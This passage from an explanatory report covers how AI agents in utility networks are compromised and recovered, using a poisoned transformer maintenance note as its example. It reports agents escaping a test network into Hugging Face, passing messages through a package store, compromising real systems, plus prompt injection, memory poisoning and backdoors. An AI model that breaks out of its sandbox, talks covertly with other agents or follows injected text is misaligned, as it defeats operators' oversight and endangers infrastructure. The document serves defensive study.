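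The incident is still the best public evidence of how far agents can get inside real networks. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers both the initial entry and the later movement between systems. In Matsuoka's summary, the main stages were:

1. The test network let agents install software through an internal package store. They exploited an unknown flaw in the store and worked their way to a machine with internet access.
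2. They took over a code-running service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up, and used it as a base.
3. They uploaded malicious dataset settings to Hugging Face, whose servers processed them and ended up running the agents' code.
4. They collected cloud credentials and moved to other machines.
5. They obtained write access to some source code and tried to use the automated build system to find more credentials. Hugging Face's security rules blocked this, and investigators found no tampering with anything it had published.

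*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team's account in SC Media, adds that the agents gained administrator rights over several clusters of machines. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

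The agents also used the package store as a message board to share technical information. OpenAI found that agents had used it to communicate as early as May. The store's designers had meant it only for installing software. A utility that separates its networked agents from its isolated ones could make the same mistake, because two agents can exchange messages through any system they can both read from and write to.

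The distributor's maintenance agent had too few tools to repeat this intrusion. OpenAI's agents could write and run their own code, and OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. The intrusion also passed only through IT systems that accepted incoming data, so it provides no evidence that agents can get past a one-way gateway or a protective relay.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each machine. In 15 week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them, according to Matsuoka. The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, but the worm also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, using the published security advisories.

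### Whether anyone has seen the whole chain

Matsuoka calls the full sequence "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own generals. It requires the shared dormant rule, the trigger, agents with enough authority to destroy important data, and a recovery that fails. As of 5 August 2026, he had found no public case of it, and no forensic confirmation that anyone had trained a backdoor into a publicly released model.

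Parts of the scenario have happened separately. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 software packages and carried code to wipe a user's files if it could neither steal data nor spread. The worm was conventional malware. The analysis Matsuoka cites doesn't show that the wiping code ran on every infected machine.

The attack on the distributor requires much less than Order 66, only one misled agent and no worm. Matsuoka's finding therefore doesn't settle whether anyone has used phishing to poison an agent's data and cause harm in a critical network. Each of the closest incidents lacks at least one of these steps.

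| Incident | Phishing | Altered agent data or instructions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | Reported | No AI agents involved | Power cuts |
| Amazon Q extension, 2025 | None reported | Yes | None, because of a syntax error |
| Salesloft's Drift agent, 2025 | Unknown | None reported | Theft of customer data |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, 2026 | None reported | Yes, start-up settings | Theft of credentials |
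| Hugging Face, 2026 | No | No | Intrusion and theft of private code |

Matsuoka's review also can't rule out cases that came to light after 5 August, and a case like T7 might never come to light. People investigate a blackout that starts with breakers opening by themselves, but an old transformer that fails after a low-priority work order looks like an ordinary misjudgement. If most utilities can't reconstruct what their agents read, as the expert quoted by Wilden believes, they would have trouble telling an attack from a misjudgement. So the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence that such attacks have happened.

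## Limiting the damage and restoring a compromised agent

The distributor can vet its training examples, filter the agent's memory and compare one meter with another, but a patient intruder may still get a false record past all these checks. It therefore also has to limit the damage a misled agent can do and be able to restore the agent's data afterwards.

### Six conditions for fleet-wide damage

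Matsuoka lists six conditions that must all hold before a hidden rule can cause lasting damage across many agents:

$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U$$

Fleet-wide damage requires six conditions. A malicious rule must be present in the agent or its data ($I$), it must survive until the attacker needs it ($D$), and something must trigger it ($T$). The agent must have authority to act ($A$), a valuable target must be within reach of that authority ($W$), and detection and recovery must fail ($U$). A defender who reliably blocks any one of these conditions prevents the fleet-wide damage.

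The false note about T7 is a much smaller attack, but the same conditions apply to it.

| Condition | At the distributor | How to block it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious rule is present | A note says T7 is new | Reject false records | Someone has to know that the note is false |
| It survives | The note stays in the maintenance system for months | Delete or recheck old records | Genuine notes have to last for years |
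| Something triggers it | A customer reports flickering lights | Filter incoming messages | The report is genuine |
| The agent has authority | It can give a transformer repair low priority | Have the ticket system refuse low priority when a transformer shows warning signs | Every route into the ticket system has to apply the rule |
| A valuable target is in reach | T7's repair depends on that ticket | Schedule inspections that no agent can cancel | Inspections take up crews' time |
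| Recovery fails | Nobody corrects the records in time, and there is no spare transformer | Protect the backups and keep a spare | A backup can't repair a transformer |

Blocking any of the first three requires a person or a program to judge what a text means or whether it is true. Matsuoka considers limits on authority and protected recovery easier to enforce, because a simple program can apply a permission the same way every time. The ticket system only has to refuse low priority for any transformer whose latest oil test, in the laboratory's own records, shows overheating, without determining whether T7 is new.

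If a filter catches 99% of false records and an intruder writes 100 of them, at least one gets through 63% of the time, assuming each has an independent chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Attackers also adapt to defences. Matsuoka cites tests in which Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for many of them.

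A limit on the agent's authority works only if something outside the model enforces it. If the distributor just adds a line to the agent's instructions forbidding low priorities for overheating transformers, enforcement depends on the same model that has been misled. The limit also fails if the agent can get around it, for example by emailing a crew directly.

A different weakness of protected recovery is that it doesn't prevent the first loss, which for the distributor is T7 itself. In Matsuoka's model, protected recovery keeps a deletion from becoming permanent or spreading across the fleet, but some files may still disappear temporarily.

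Damage on the scale Matsuoka analyses also requires a way to reach many agents, and he identifies three:

$$\text{fleet-wide damage} = C \wedge \bigl[(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P\bigr]$$

The symbol $\vee$ means "or". A shared model or extension may carry the rule to many agents ($R_I$), or an attacker may plant it later in data they share ($R_S$). Either way, the trigger must also reach many of those agents ($R_T$). Instead, agents may pass the infection to one another ($R_P$).

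A company that can't rely on blocking any of the six conditions can try to close these three routes instead, but it has to close all of them. Even if the distributor checks every software update, an altered repair procedure can still mislead all four of its agents. Blocking $R_T$ and $R_P$ is enough, and so is blocking $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$.

### Limiting what each agent can do

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent that isn't in a trusted register. If two of the distributor's agents share an account, the company can't shut one out without stopping the other, and its logs can't show which of them acted. CISA and its partners add that logs should distinguish an AI system from ordinary machines and human users. Separate identities add administrative work, because someone has to issue and withdraw keys and keep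 comparing the register with the agents that are running. They also don't prevent bad decisions, such as the work order for T7, which correctly carries the maintenance agent's name.

Short-lived permissions mainly limit the damage from a stolen credential. The agent receives a credential that covers one job, such as reading the alarms on one line, and expires when the job ends. A thief then has minutes to use it, unless they can also renew it. A credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime. According to Matsuoka, the attacker who altered Amazon's Q extension used a token they had found in the extension's build settings, and the token had inappropriate permissions.

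A company that relies on short-lived credentials needs a service that issues them continuously, and if that service fails, every agent stops. Short-lived credentials also offer little protection against poisoned data, because an agent misled by that data still receives a fresh credential for each job.

Separating reading from acting does more against prompt injection. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest distinct roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the distributor, one agent would read fault reports and notes but have no access to the ticket system. It would fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the transformer's number and the symptom, and a second agent would open the ticket using only the form. The form would have no field for a command hidden in a fault report. But if it includes an installation date, the false date for T7 would still reach the second agent.

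This kind of separation can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL, a research system that keeps outside data from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while maintaining its security guarantee.

Network isolation can stop stolen data from leaving and worms from entering, provided the machine is really cut off. Matsuoka describes a review in which Anthropic examined 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its models had reached and compromised real organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. A defender should therefore test the isolation by trying to connect out from the machine, instead of trusting a diagram or written instructions.

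Isolation is also difficult for a company that rents its agent from a cloud provider. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against a ChatGPT research agent, the agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the customer's network monitoring could have missed it. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw. CISA and its partners advise utilities to ask vendors whether their products can run on the utility's premises without a constant internet connection. A utility that runs its agent this way has to maintain the model and hardware itself.

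The agent also shouldn't be able to alter its own logs. The harness or the ticket system can write them to storage that accepts new entries but no changes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In their example, this would have stopped the patching agent from erasing the firewall's records.

For one agent, searching and protecting the logs is probably harder than storing them. If the distributor's agent handles 200 cases a day and the harness saves a megabyte of text for each, a year's logs take up about 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But an investigator would have to find the important sentence in all that text, and the logs contain customers' details and information about the network that an intruder would want. The logs are also useless if the company deletes them too early, since a 90-day log would not show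 who wrote a note eight months ago.

### Approval outside the model

A company can put a program, usually called a broker, between the agent and its tools to check every proposed action against fixed rules. The broker can allow routine actions, refuse forbidden ones and send the rest to a person. ASD's ACSC and its partners stress that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that makes this choice can be misled into skipping the approval.

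For T7, a useful rule would let the agent raise a repair's priority without approval but require a dispatcher to confirm any low priority for a transformer. This would make more work for dispatchers and send crews to some healthy equipment. An intruder could also exploit the rule by filing many false fault reports, so that every job becomes urgent and crews reach T7 late.

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard when people have to give it too often. Suppose a dispatcher approves 50 work orders a day and one in 10,000 rests on a false record. The dispatcher will see a bad one about once every 200 working days, and it will look much like the others. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, warns of "prompt fatigue", in which people stop reading the requests they approve, and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer. CISA and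 its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors.

It helps to ask the dispatcher less often and to provide evidence the agent didn't choose. If the screen shows the laboratory's oil test beside the draft, the dispatcher has a reason to question the claim that T7 is new.

For decisions of moderate importance, ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents agree. This could catch a random mistake, but it is a poor defence against a false record that they all read.

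### Whether critical networks should use agents

Official advice differs on how tightly a utility should restrict its agents. In their five-nation guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, may behave differently during tests, and depend on security tools and standards that are still immature. Until these improve, the agencies would prioritise being able to reverse an action over efficiency. The limit is less strict than it sounds, though, because the same guidance includes approval rules for high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work should never take.

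AI Now goes further and advises against using agents in critical infrastructure, national security or cyber defence. It bases this advice partly on a demonstration that The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. Two researchers, Milanov and Khlaaf, asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check outside code for security problems. The agents could approve their own commands, and hidden instructions could make them run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

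AI Now blames the design of language models, which can't reliably tell untrusted data from instructions, and it doesn't expect developers to fix this within the model. It also rejects human approval as a remedy, because people under time pressure will approve requests without examining them.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of ASD's ACSC, was more favourable towards agents in a notice issued on 24 July in response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The directorate called agents a potential "force multiplier for cyber defenders" because they could help organisations respond to increasingly sophisticated attacks. It advised starting with lower-risk uses, keeping human approval for sensitive actions, and giving agents more freedom only as confidence in them grows.

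The notice directs readers to the five-nation guidance, so the directorate apparently sees no conflict between the two. But security work is usually sensitive, because a defensive agent reads a company's logs and may be able to block its users. The notice makes more sense if the guidance's low-risk limit is a starting point, but the wording of the guidance suggests a lasting boundary.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published four principles for using AI in operational technology (OT): understand AI, consider whether it suits the OT task, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They advise owners who choose AI to limit its active control of equipment when no person is involved, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual work.

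These agencies worry about unreliable output and about staff losing the skills to run equipment by hand. They suggest training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or the sound and feel of a machine. In their worked example, a fictional AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and they list the risk that the company replaces equipment too early. T7 illustrates the opposite risk, that the company acts too late.

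These positions differ on whether the distributor should use its agent. AI Now would reject the agent, which reads reports from the public and influences decisions about equipment. Under the five-nation guidance, the answer depends on whether setting a repair's priority counts as low-risk. Calling it low-risk is reasonable for a broken streetlight but not for a transformer that supplies a hospital. The OT principles could allow an agent that only makes recommendations, if it reads exported data and its advice goes through the company's usual approval process.

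AI Now's premise is well supported, since the same weakness appears throughout the prompt injection experiments. AI Now's demonstration shows less about an agent that can't run code, because a broker can block a forbidden command even when the model has been misled. Its case is stronger on bad advice, because a broker can't easily refuse a low-priority ticket when opening such tickets is part of the agent's job.

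But removing the agent wouldn't remove the false note, which could also mislead a dispatcher. None of these positions is based on a comparison of how often agents and dispatchers get such decisions wrong. Until someone makes that comparison, the distributor could reasonably let the agent draft every ticket but set priorities only for minor faults.

### Stopping the agent and dating the first false write

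Suppose T7 fails on 12 January and investigators suspect the maintenance agent. The distributor should first suspend the agent and return its work to dispatchers. It should not delete the agent, because the agent's memory and settings are evidence. Matsuoka also recommends turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation between agents and making shared storage read-only, so that nothing can spread during the investigation. These steps work even if nobody has found the false record yet.

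Next, the company revokes the credentials of the agent and of any account the intruder may have used. For the planner's account, it also revokes tokens that she or the intruder granted to other applications.

Investigators then copy the logs, documents, memory, search indexes, instructions, extensions and model version before anyone repairs them. They record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so they can later prove the copy is unaltered. They should also suspend the automatic deletion of old backups, or the company will lose another day's backup every night.

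Investigators should use the server's timestamp to date the first false write, because an intruder can type any date into a note. They find that someone added the note about T7 on 14 May, two days after the planner's account logged in from an unfamiliar device. The note might not be the intruder's first change, so investigators need to check everything the account wrote from 12 May onwards. They also need to look for other accounts accessed from the same device, and for earlier signs of the intruder.

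### Why a recent backup brings the poison back

The distributor keeps nightly backups for 90 days and puts one copy a year on disconnected storage.

| Date | What happened | Would a backup from that night be clean? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | The company makes its yearly disconnected copy | Yes |
| 12 May | The intruder takes over the planner's account | Yes, if they have changed nothing yet |
| 14 May | The intruder adds the false note about T7 | No |
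| 9 June | The company notices a strange login and resets the planner's password | No, because the note is still there |
| 14 October | The company makes the oldest nightly backup that it still has in January | No |
| 3 November | The agent gives T7 low priority and saves a case record that calls it new | No, and there are now two false records |
| 12 January | T7 fails | No |

Restoring the backup from 11 January would restore both false records. The backup from 14 October predates the November case record but contains the note, so the agent could repeat its mistake and write the record again. Although the backup software has worked properly, every nightly backup is poisoned, because the note is 243 days old and the company keeps those backups for only 90 days.

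The copy from 1 May is clean, but restoring it alone would erase more than eight months of genuine maintenance notes. The agent would have no record of transformers that crews had replaced or faults they had found, so its advice could be dangerous.

The agent must also have no access to the disconnected copy, because an agent that can delete both the data and its backups could leave the company with no way to recover. Matsuoka recommends keeping backup credentials away from ordinary agents and preventing agents from shortening how long the company keeps its backups.

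### Rebuilding the records and the model

Matsuoka recommends rebuilding each store from records of known origin instead of restoring a whole database. The distributor can start with the copy from 1 May and add the later notes whose origin it can verify. If the department writes 200 notes a week, that is about 7,300 notes. The distributor holds back only the notes that the planner's account wrote between 12 May and 9 June. If there are 60 and each takes three minutes to check, the planner can review them in three hours.

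The agent's memory needs the same treatment. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), Srivastava and He found that poisoned records of supposedly successful work kept influencing an agent until someone cleaned or rebuilt its memory. Deleting the original records may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where copies can remain, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn and shared stores.

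If the harness recorded which documents the agent read in each case, investigators can find every memory that relied on the planner's suspect notes. If not, the safest course is to discard everything the agent saved after 14 May. The memory from March about false alarms in wet weather would remain, because it is in the May copy.

Researchers are also developing tools to repair an agent's memory, with some limits:

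- *MemAudit* (2026) traces harmful behaviour back to suspicious memories and removes them. It can delete useful memories by mistake, and it may miss poison when nobody notices the harm. At the distributor, someone would have to recognise the low-priority ticket as harmful before the search could begin.
- *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakly activating memories to expose poisoned ones, then suppressing those while keeping the rest. In a test with several cooperating agents, the system completed about 93% of its tasks despite malicious information. That figure measures completed tasks, not how much of the poison it removed.

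The distributor has to replace or retrain the model only if the intruder affected its training data. The planner's account couldn't add fine-tuning examples, so the model is probably sound. If the intruder had used a dispatcher's account, the distributor would need to return to a model version from before the break-in and fine-tune it again without the suspect corrections, because training the poisoned version further may not remove a backdoor.

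Extensions and standing instructions should come from signed or otherwise trusted copies. The distributor also has to rebuild the other three agents' records before resuming synchronisation, or the parts agent may pass the claim that T7 is new back to the maintenance agent.

None of this reverses decisions the agent has already influenced. Dispatchers need to recheck the open low-priority work orders that relied on the planning agent's suspect notes and restore any inspections it dropped. They should do this while the agent is suspended, since another transformer may be close to failure.

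### Testing before reconnecting

The distributor can first run the rebuilt agent on old cases without letting it open tickets. One test should repeat the fault report about T7 with the correct records for November. Twenty runs without a mistake would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent that errs 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$).

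The tests should also cover restarting the agent, summarising its memory and restoring a backup, since poisoned data can return at any of these points. Matsuoka advises recording separately whether the agent recognised an attack, whether it refused, whether an outside control blocked the action, and whether the company recovered. Only outside controls and recovery remain dependable when an attacker has compromised the model or its data.

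If the tests go well, the company can restore access in stages, beginning with reading and drafting. The company should replace the credentials and check the broker's rules before it reconnects the agent to other agents or lets it open tickets. The tests can't rule out another false note that affects the agent only during a fault nobody simulated, so dispatchers should continue to confirm every low priority for a transformer after the agent returns to service.
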